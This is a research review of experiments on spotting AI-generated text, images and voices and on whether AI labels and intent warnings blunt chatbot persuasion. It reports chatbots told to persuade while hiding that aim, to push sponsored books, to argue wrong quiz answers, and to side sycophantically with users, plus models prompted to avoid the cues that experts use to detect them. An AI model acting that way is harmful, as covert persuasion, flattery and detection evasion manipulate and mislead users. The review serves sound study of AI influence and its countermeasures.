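Untrained readers often rely on misleading cues. In the preprint of the Czech experiment, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that a human had written the more readable passage. They also expected AI to sound stiff and formal. The novices in Russell and colleagues' study took any fancy word as a sign of AI and thought people write more grammatically than machines.

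The experts paid attention to words that the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They noticed, for example, that the models kept listing things in threes. Some other cues, such as quotations in which every interviewee talks the same way, would be harder for a sender to remove with a search-and-replace.

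*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) looked for cues that work across languages. Its 19 annotators, who were language researchers and students, judged texts in their native languages, nine in all, and averaged 87.6% accuracy. They usually had a human and an AI text to compare. The human texts gave more specific names, dates and figures, referred more to local culture and religion, and varied more in length and tone. But the annotator for Arabic tweets and the one for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles each scored 50%. Tweets are so short that they contain few cues, which makes AI hard to spot in political posts.

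Cues also stop working when the models change. Russell and colleagues found that 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mentioned someone named Emily or Sarah. OpenAI's next model, o1-pro, tended to use the names of real people. It also used more slang and contractions, which one of the experts had treated as signs of a human author. That expert detected 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-pro's.

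Senders can make AI text harder to recognise by editing it. Russell and colleagues found that having a model paraphrase its own articles made almost no difference to how well experts detected them. They then had the experts list the clues they used, and told o1-pro to avoid them. The expert who had already been struggling caught none of the new AI articles. The other four still caught between 87% and 100%, but one of them also wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles, up from 3% in the first round. When Wang and colleagues described the differences between human and AI text in their prompts, the new texts at least partly closed the gap in more than half of cases.

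Descriptions of AI writing can conflict, which can confuse readers. In early 2025, Russell and colleagues listed flawless grammar and an absence of dashes among the signs of AI. A year later, Amazon customers in Dibia's *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cited bad grammar and long dashes instead. The models may have changed, or the customers may have been wrong.

Detection software is also less reliable on some models and texts than on others. According to *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), one detector caught 99.6% of answers by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 82.7% of answers by the later Gemini 3.0 Pro. At the same setting, it wrongly flagged 44% of the human texts in another collection.

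Yet AI text still contains plenty of evidence about its origin. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model at the end of 2026, traced 971 of 973 texts to the right AI laboratory from a single sample each. It had trouble with some recent releases from other developers, and attributed nearly every text by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Mail providers and browsers could use such models for their readers, as they already use spam filters, if they could keep false alarms rare enough.

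### Images, voices and video

People are somewhat better at recognising AI voices and images than AI text. In Ramos's review, all three results on voices were clearly above chance, as were three of the seven on images. The evidence on video is partly a comparison with software. *Is this real?* found that people outperformed detection software on deepfake videos but tended to accept deepfake photographs as real.

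Training can help too, and its effect may last. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, taught 524 people to look for faults in AI-generated faces, such as misshapen teeth or hair that merges into the skin. Accuracy improved for most of the five image generators they tested, and it hadn't declined significantly among the 342 people who came back five months later. Faces from newer generators weren't always harder to spot. However, people generally gained more from training on a particular generator's faults than from general advice, which suggests some of the lessons would need updating. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, also found that being good at spotting fake faces didn't make people good at spotting fake voices.

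### Suspicion in book reviews

Outside experiments, nobody asks readers who wrote a text, so they have to suspect AI on their own. Dibia looked for such suspicion in 863 Amazon reviews that gave three stars or fewer to 78 bestselling books. A language model picked out the reviews that accused a book of being AI-written, and Dibia checked its choices by hand. There were 38 such reviews, or 4.4% of the sample. Thirteen of them were about books on generative AI, and they made up 35% of the sampled reviews in that category. The share did not exceed 6% in any other category.

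Some accusations had good evidence behind them. Reviewers of gardening books complained about an author who didn't seem to exist, photographs of the wrong plants, and a figure in a colouring book with leaves growing out of its head. But 7 of the 36 accusations Dibia could classify came with no evidence, and another 7 were mainly complaints that the book was shallow. Two reviewers made the accusation about books from 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT existed. Reviewers apparently now use "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing.

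Readers' explanations for a book's faults also varied with its subject. Among reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content, 13% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4% if it was about history, gardening or self-help. Reading about chatbots may have made reviewers more likely to suspect AI. Alternatively, more of the books about AI may have been AI-written, since many were self-published and self-published books drew more suspicion. Dibia's data can't separate the two explanations.

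These reviewers were already disappointed, and many seem to have blamed AI for it. If suspicion usually starts this way, it will protect people mainly against bad AI writing, because a reader who finds a message clear and convincing has no complaint to explain. But Dibia measured suspicion only in critical reviews, so we don't know how many satisfied readers also suspected AI.

The suspicion did not visibly hurt the books either. Those with at least one accusation had a median bestseller rank of 5.5 in their category, against 7 for the rest. The most frequently accused book averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its most prominent critical reviews said that AI had written it. The sample included only bestsellers, so the study would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the bestseller lists.

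### How often a suspicion is right

When a reader flags a message as AI-made, the chance that it really is depends on three things: the share of all messages that are AI-made (p), the share of AI messages that the reader flags (h, the hit rate), and the share of human messages that the reader flags by mistake (f, the false-alarm rate). The formula is:

chance that a flagged message is AI-made = ph / (ph + (1−p)f)

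The numerator is the share of all messages that are AI-made and that the reader flags. The denominator is that share plus the share that are human-written but flagged.

Suppose that 30% of messages are AI-made. An ordinary reader flags 60% of those and 40% of the human ones, while an expert flags 95% and 5%. These numbers are illustrations, though the experiments above produced similar ones. For every 1,000 messages:

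| | Ordinary reader | Expert reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI messages flagged | 180 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Human messages flagged | 280 of 700 | 35 of 700 |
| Chance that a flagged message is AI-made | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Chance that an unflagged message is AI-made | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Most of the messages that the ordinary reader flags were written by humans. If this reader discounts every message they flag, they will wrongly discount 280 human messages and miss 120 AI messages. The novices in Russell and colleagues' study would do even worse. With their hit and false-alarm rates, a flag would raise the chance that a message is AI-made from 30% to just 32%.

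The expert's judgments are far more useful, but they also depend on how common AI messages are. If only 2% of messages were AI-made, the expert's flags would be right 28% of the time, because even a low error rate across so many human messages would produce more false flags than correct ones.

If 80% of messages were AI-made, even the ordinary reader's flags would be right 86% of the time, but flagging messages at random would be right 80% of the time. And 73% of the messages this reader accepted as human would be AI-made.

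## Does knowing that a message is AI-made reduce its effect?

If a platform labels a message as AI-written, readers don't have to guess its origin from stock phrases or suspicious names. The label may or may not also make the message less persuasive.

Researchers have measured the effect of labels in two ways. Some ask people to rate a labelled message or its author, for instance on accuracy or trustworthiness. Others ask people their opinion on an issue before and after they read the message, and compare the change with and without a label. Only the second method measures persuasion, because a voter could rate a leaflet about the tram line as untrustworthy and still like the tram line more after reading it.

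### Ratings

People who admit to using AI lose some trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this across many kinds of work, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that in these experiments, students' trust in a professor dropped by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using AI 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had checked the output, didn't prevent the loss. People who used AI a lot themselves reacted the same way. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

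These participants were judging a person who had used AI, often for work they expected the person to do without it. A student, for example, can resent a professor for using AI to grade and still trust the grade. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how using AI affects a person's reputation than of how persuasive AI-written arguments are.

In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments in which people rated news headlines as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when the headlines were labeled as AI-generated. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether an AI or a person had written it. They attributed the effect to people taking the label to mean that no human had been involved.

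*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against the explanation that readers distrust AI news only because they assume nobody checked it. In the study, 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. A one-line notice about the use of AI didn't lower readers' trust, but a detailed notice did, even though it said that a human had reviewed the article. The sample was small, however, and everyone started with the articles that had no notice, so the order may explain some of the drop in trust.

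Both notices also made readers more likely to spend a token to see an article's source. Checking a source is more useful than distrust because it can lead readers to believe accurate articles.

Most of these participants had signed up for research, so they may not be typical. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults and again found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate. The label's other effects were limited.

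### Changes of opinion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, others saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

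Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The effects of messages with an AI label and messages with no label differed by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). This result is hard to reconcile with a label that removes more than about a fifth of the effect. Messages with a human label raised support by about one point more than those with an AI label, but that gap could easily be chance. Older participants were an exception, and responded less to messages labeled as AI-made than to those labeled as human-made.

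The participants didn't rate the labelled messages as less accurate either, so this experiment doesn't show that people can think badly of a message and still be persuaded by it. In the headline experiments, labels did lower accuracy ratings. One likely reason for the difference is that a headline makes a claim without an argument, so readers have little to judge except the source. The messages in this experiment gave reasons and evidence, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors by hand. The word "expert" in the label may also have offset some distrust.

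Images fit this explanation. A photograph of a flooded hospital is evidence of a flood only if somebody was there with a camera, so a label saying that an AI made the picture removes most of its value as evidence. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with misleading AI images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. An argument for paying student athletes doesn't lose its logic in the same way when the reader learns that an AI wrote it.

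Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, using policies that few people had strong views on. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with live conversations. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The researchers had picked policies on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. They instructed the bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

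A control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then chatted with a banner above and below the conversation. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group and 13.1 in the labelled group. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it.

A small difference like this doesn't by itself show that labels have no effect, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as negligible. They then tested two hypotheses, that the label lowers persuasion by 3.7 points or more and that it raises persuasion by at least as much, and rejected both.

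The test does not rule out a modest effect. A cut of 3.7 points would have been 29% of the control group's shift, which many people would consider worthwhile. The estimate is more informative. After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the label's effect was 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08), so the label might still have prevented up to about a sixth of the persuasion, but probably not more.

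The label could add little because almost all participants already knew they were talking to an AI. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked them afterwards whom they had talked with, 98 to 99% in every group said an AI chatbot, including the group without a label. Almost 30% of the control group remembered a label they had never seen. The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people who know they are talking to one, and that telling them again doesn't reduce the effect. To measure the effect of knowing, researchers need a comparison group that believes it is talking to a person.

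### When people think the AI is human

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 participants to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, then discuss it with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between participants who were told they were talking to an AI and those who were told it was an expert.

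The deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% later described the speaker in terms that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the "expert" group, but the result also held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

A similar experiment had a different outcome. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among participants who knew they were talking to an AI. It fell by nearly 6 points more among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a social worker in training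 or a communication student. The researchers had expected the AI label to make the messages more persuasive because people would see an AI as neutral, but participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more cautious about language models since the earlier study, through bad experiences and bad press. We would expect this if audiences were learning to discount AI. But the two studies differ in subject, participants and model, so the comparison can't show a trend. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the rest of that group may have been unusually trusting. And the AI wrote in a deliberately human style in both groups, which may have seemed odd to people who knew it was an AI.

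Older evidence mostly suggests that the effect is small. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments, in which AI and human sources were about equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. However, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. Knowing that a source is an AI probably reduces its influence on some subjects, most likely health, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it removes most of that influence.

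### Telling people about the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same card as the second group, with added text. This text said that the chatbot had been instructed to change the reader's opinion and not to admit this, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, half as much as in the other two. The estimated effect of the longer card on support was negative for all 60 policies.

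These people sent slightly more messages than the control group and reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign behind it and favoured stronger penalties for it, which gives campaigns a reason not to volunteer this information.

The card combined several pieces of information, and we can't tell which of them mattered. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose might put people on guard more than learning that it has a purpose. A campaign that discloses its aim would have no such orders to reveal, so it might lose less of its effect.

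Orchinik and Rand gave participants in their experiments a less detailed warning. They told them that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. This general version did not state that the participant's own chatbot would do so.

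In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined answers to four opinion questions with a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some saw only the general warning, and others also learned which side the chatbot had been told to take. This extra detail made no detectable difference.

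Across both studies, the warnings cut attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The pooled absolute reduction was small, about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. In the second study alone, the effect of the general warning was borderline statistically significant.

The 48% figure also depends on a rough measure of persuasion. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nothing has persuaded them. This tendency probably caused some of the change in the group without a warning. A warning couldn't have prevented that part of the change, so it may have prevented more than 48% of the real persuasion.

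A bias in the other direction is also possible. People who have just read that an AI might manipulate them may not want to admit that it changed their minds, and so may report less change than they underwent. All experiments that rely on reported opinions have this problem, and none of those described here can rule it out completely.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report some evidence that people do resist persuasion. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, for instance that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT, instructed to stick to the truth, tried to change their minds over three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read the same text plus true but unflattering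 details about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Without any notice, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 among those who read about the training data, and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The stronger notice reduced the share of people who abandoned the view altogether from 34% to 22%. People who had seen it also wrote more and argued more, according to a language model's comparison of the transcripts. They seem to have actively resisted the chatbot's arguments rather than simply dismissing it as biased.

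Another group read a milder notice saying that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools and not as the last word. This notice, which is similar to a line many chatbots already carry, had no detectable effect.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's result also shows that resisting a message isn't always good for the person who resists. The chatbot was defending the view of most economists, and people who saw the notice kept more of their misconceptions. A politician could have the same effect by calling a chatbot biased without any evidence.

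### Two cases in which warnings did little

Some warnings about an AI's motives work less well than this. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose a free e-book with help from a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choices would have produced a 20% rate. When they instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. When they also warned people in advance that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and labeled each of those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one.

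The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Judging by the reported standard errors, the true reduction could have been as large as 12 points. Even a reduction that large would have left people choosing sponsored books more than twice as often as chance. Many people also seem not to have used the warning. Participants averaged only 35% accuracy when asked which books the chatbot had favoured, although the labels had been clearly visible.

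The other case concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, but this label had no effect. Others saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these banners added that such agreement harms relationships.

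The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. But those people remained about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings can change how people see an AI without changing its influence on them. Such a warning might do harm if it convinces people or regulators that the problem has been dealt with.

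The gap is less clear than that conclusion suggests, because the banners didn't change people's perceptions much either. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 SD with each of the stronger banners, and people's conviction that they had been right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 SD. These drops are similar in size, but only those in perceived objectivity passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. By the study's preregistered standard, the results on conviction were too imprecise to count as evidence of no effect. The evidence for a gap is stronger for willingness to make amends, where the estimated effects were close to zero.

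### An explanation, and how well it fits

A simple explanation fits most of these results. A notice weakens a message if it gives people a new reason to doubt something the message depends on. An argument depends on the speaker having chosen the evidence fairly, since few readers can check what the speaker left out. Readers have reason to doubt that fairness if they learn that somebody told the AI to persuade them, but little reason if they learn only that an AI wrote the argument.

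To make the results comparable, the table shows the share of the original influence that each notice removed. For the book experiment, influence means choices of sponsored books above the 20% expected by chance.

| Notice | Experiment | Influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on a written message | Gallegos and colleagues | about 0% |
| AI label on a chatbot | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | about 0% |
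| AI systems may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | about 2%, not significant |
| Training data favour the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |
| AI can be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 48%, all warnings pooled |
| This AI has orders to persuade you | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 50% |
| Chatbot promotes labelled books | Salvi and colleagues | 14%, not significant |

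The AI label on a chatbot failed because it gave people no new information. The label on a written message was news to many people, since only 31% of those who saw no label guessed that an AI wrote it, but it gave them no reason to think the evidence was lopsided. The vague notice about bias left out the direction of the bias and any motive for it. The experiment by Ballot and colleagues also fits this explanation, because participants thought the AI was less neutral than a person. This evidence is weaker, though, because the researchers asked about neutrality only after the conversation, when people who hadn't been persuaded may have thought less of their partner.

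The explanation fits the results on books and quarrels less well. People who know a chatbot is promoting certain books have good reason to doubt its recommendations, and people who know it flatters have good reason to doubt its praise. Perhaps participants did not want to resist, since a sponsored book may still be a good one and few people look for flaws in the argument that they were right. In the political experiments, by contrast, the chatbot usually argued against what the participant believed.

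If that were the whole explanation, an intent warning should provoke more resistance in people who oppose the chatbot's position than in people who already share it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could test this because their participants included both groups. Opponents were angrier and argued back more overall, but the warning didn't increase either response more in opponents than in supporters. This result counts against the explanation, at least for policy arguments.

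Another explanation may be that the warnings differed in strength. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card made people wait ten seconds, quoted the chatbot's instructions word for word, and raised people's awareness of being persuaded by about half an SD. The banners about sycophancy were two or three sentences long and reduced trust by less than a fifth of an SD. An experiment that showed people a card like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's before a flattering conversation would help to separate these explanations. If the card still had no influence on whether people apologised, flattery would probably be harder to resist than argument.

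### The hundredth warning

Every warning experiment described here tested people in a single session, usually with one conversation, so none measured what a warning does after people have seen it many times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list this as a limitation of their study and say the effect may weaken as users get used to the disclosure.

There are good reasons to expect the effect of a warning about AI to fade with repetition. People stop paying attention to security warnings within weeks, even when the warnings are useful, and a banner that always looks the same above a chat window is especially prone to the same habituation. Resisting persuasion also seems to take effort. People who had read about the chatbot's aim or bias wrote more and looked harder for flaws, and few people would do that in every conversation for a year.

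A warning can also lose its value by appearing too widely. Suppose a law requires every chatbot to warn users that it may be trying to persuade them, and one conversation in 200 involves a hidden campaign. A user who takes the warning seriously will be suspicious for no reason in the other 199. Most people would sensibly stop reacting, much as they ignore notices that a product may contain nuts. A warning that appeared only on chatbots instructed to persuade would stay useful for longer.

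A warning may stop making a difference because people have learned from it. After a hundred showings, they may know that campaigns use chatbots to persuade them and be on their guard with or without the reminder. An experiment that compared warned and unwarned conversations at that point would find no difference, but it would also find none if people had stopped reading the warning. Comparing these people with others who have never seen it would distinguish the two explanations. If the experienced group is harder to persuade even without the warning, they have learned from it, whereas if both groups are equally easy to persuade, its effect has worn off.

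Only the second outcome would lastingly reduce AI influence. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked as well as the specific one, which is mildly encouraging because a general lesson is easier to apply to other chatbots. But their participants read the warning just before the conversation, so the result shows that people can apply the lesson right after reading it, not whether they would remember it a month later.

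### What people infer from a missing label

Labels also change how people see unlabelled messages. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false news stories carry a fact-checker's warning, people believe the unmarked ones more because they assume somebody has checked them. This is called the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labelling works.

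An AI label gives people less reason for this inference, since humans can also make things up, but people seem to draw it anyway. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in Europe and the United States 24 social media posts with pictures. Half the pictures came from an AI and half from people, and half of each kind accompanied a true claim. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels on all the AI pictures, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

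When AI pictures were labeled, people correctly rejected about 85% of the false claims that came with them, compared with 82% without labels. But with labels in use, people also rejected more of the true claims that came with AI pictures and believed more of the false claims that came with human-made ones. They were treating the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, when it only showed that AI had made the picture.

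To find out whether people had become better judges overall, the researchers used a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a distance on the normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims at the same rate scores zero, however trusting or suspicious they are. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person with no leaning towards belief or disbelief would therefore be right about 59% of the time without labels and 58% with them. The loss is tiny and only just statistically significant, but the labels didn't help people tell true from false.

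It isn't certain that this spillover happens with text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found none in their experiments with headlines. But the mixture of labelled and unlabelled items does seem to matter in other ways. In an older study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people trusted Airbnb profiles less for being AI-written only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles.

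If people do trust unlabelled items more, some of that trust goes to AI content that platforms have failed to label. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The auditors uploaded AI content that carried standard signals of its origin, and the platforms labelled 61% of it. Of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects that experts had identified, 33% had a label.

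Suppose that 30% of the posts in a feed are AI-made, and that the platform never labels a human post by mistake. If it labels 61% of the AI posts, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made is 0.117 ÷ 0.817, or 14%. If it labels 33%, the chance is 22%. A missing label should therefore make a reader somewhat less suspicious, but it is far from proof that a human wrote the post. The unlabelled AI posts are also likely to include those whose makers removed the signals on purpose. Readers most need to know about these senders, and partial labelling may make them more credible.

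### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people, such as chatbots, to make sure those people know they are interacting with an AI. According to LeeYouk, the Act also requires AI companies to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form and requires the disclosure of deepfakes. It exempts some standard edits from the marking rule and adapts the disclosure rule for obviously artistic or satirical works. Most editorial use of AI by news organisations falls outside the Act, according to Prajod and colleagues.

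Rauchfleisch and Jungherr imitated Article 50's rule for chatbots with their second group, using the official badge in the week before the rule took effect. Such a notice would tell something important to a person who believes they are talking to a human volunteer, and people may have a right to know it whether or not it changes their minds. But it appears to do almost nothing to protect people against persuasion by an obvious chatbot. The rule on deepfakes is better supported, because labels on AI images do reduce belief in what the images seem to show.

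The EU requires more of political advertisers. Under Regulation 2024/900, they must identify an advertisement as political and name its sponsor. If they use personal data to target it, they must also explain the main criteria they used to choose the recipient. The regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose it as a model for regulating them. Under their proposal, a campaign's chatbot would have to disclose its goal and its instructions.

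Such a rule would depend on campaigns telling the truth about their instructions, so the researchers want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Even then, it would mostly affect identifiable senders in countries that enforce it. A covert influence operation wouldn't include a disclosure, and its targets might take the absence to mean that nobody was trying to persuade them.

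## Does an AI persuader lose force with repeated contact?

Even without disclosure, people could learn from experience. If a chatbot keeps misleading someone, they may catch some of its errors and trust it less the next time. But repeated contact could also make a chatbot more persuasive if it is usually right, because people then have a reason to believe it. Few experiments have followed the same people through more than one or two conversations, and their results are mixed.

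### Ten questions with the same persuader

The most direct evidence comes from a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Americans answered ten two-choice questions while a chat partner tried to influence each answer. The questions were a mix of trivia, short-term forecasts, and questions that paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation had no written language. The partner was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human partners earned a bonus. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that the partner's advice "may or may not be helpful".

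Compliance, the share of answers that matched what the persuader had argued for, was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with humans. Claude's lead was largest on wrong answers, which people accepted 45.7% of the time from Claude and 35.4% of the time from a person. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right, compared with 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for a wrong one.

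Claude's lead over human persuaders, who were trying to win money, shrank as the quiz went on. Compliance with Claude began about 13 percentage points higher and fell by about 1 point with each further question, while compliance with the humans stayed level. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 began about 7 points above the humans from the original study and lost 0.8 points per question. If these declines were steady, Claude was still about 4 points ahead of the humans at the tenth question, and DeepSeek was roughly level with them.

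Compliance clearly fell only when the AI argued for wrong answers. With Claude, it dropped by 1.58 points per question when the AI argued for wrong answers and by 0.45 points when it argued for right ones, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. The figures for DeepSeek were similar, at 1.29 and 0.43.

Liu and colleagues also measured compliance after quiz takers had seen through the AI, meaning that it argued for a wrong answer and they remained at least 80% confident in the right one. After such an experience, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, and compliance with DeepSeek fell from 67.0% to 57.4%. Compliance with human persuaders barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

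Learning is a more plausible explanation for this drop than prior knowledge, though other explanations remain possible. People who see through a false claim probably know more than average and would comply less anyway, but that should also have lowered compliance with the human persuaders, and it didn't.

### Lost trust, or a tiresome style?

Simple measures of repetition give little support to the idea that quiz takers grew tired of how the AI wrote. On average, 44.5% of the words in Claude's messages had already appeared in its earlier ones, compared with 43.4% for the human persuaders, and the overlap grew faster for the humans. When the researchers had a newer Claude model count repetitive phrases and rhetorical habits, it found an average of 5.3 for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for the humans. However, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, so there was far more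 text from Claude in which to find them.

If the quiz takers had tired of Claude's style or lost trust in it generally, they should have complied less whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Claude wrote both kinds of argument in the same way, and both affected accuracy, raising it by 12 points when Claude argued for right answers and lowering it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Yet the estimated fall in compliance was less than a third as steep for right answers. The quiz takers may have kept listening to Claude but compared its claims more carefully with what they knew. That would be better for them than discounting everything it wrote, because they could reject its false claims and still benefit from its good advice.

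Quiz takers seem to have reacted to how the models wrote rather than to the mere idea of talking to an AI. About half of the people with a human partner wrongly thought it was an AI, but they complied as much as those who knew it was a person, and neither group became more resistant to wrong arguments over time. With only about 160 people in each group, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. The models' confidence is one possible explanation. Claude used words such as "definitely" and "absolutely" more often than human persuaders did, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them. Liu and colleagues cite older research in which confident speakers seemed more credible until their claims turned out to be false, after which their confidence could count against them.

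The AI may also have become worse at defending wrong answers. Claude and DeepSeek kept every earlier chat with a quiz taker in memory, and language models can follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often chatbots in similar experiments abandoned the answer they were told to defend. When that answer was false, they abandoned it in 2% of first conversations and 13% of fifth ones. When it was true, they abandoned it only once in 1,467 conversations. If the chatbots in the quiz also abandoned false answers more often over time, compliance with wrong arguments would have fallen even if the quiz takers had learned nothing. However, some of the increase probably came from harder questions at the end, and GPT-5, the newest model in these experiments, never abandoned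 its assigned answer.

Liu and colleagues did not plan these analyses in advance, so a new experiment needs to confirm the results. The session took about half an hour, which is too short to tell whether anyone was warier the next day or with a different chatbot. Both models are also about two years old. The most important limitation is that the quiz had checkable answers. Someone who knows that Darwin sailed on the Beagle can catch an AI that denies it, but readers usually can't check a claim that a new tram line will ruin local shops.

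### When people find out the truth

Jones and colleagues tested whether people need to see the right answers to learn whom to trust. Their students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the largest experiment, with 420 students, the researchers randomly varied whether the AI was right in all of the first four rounds or wrong in all of them. They also varied whether students saw the correct answer after each round. In the fifth round, the AI always argued against the correct answer the student had been most sure of.

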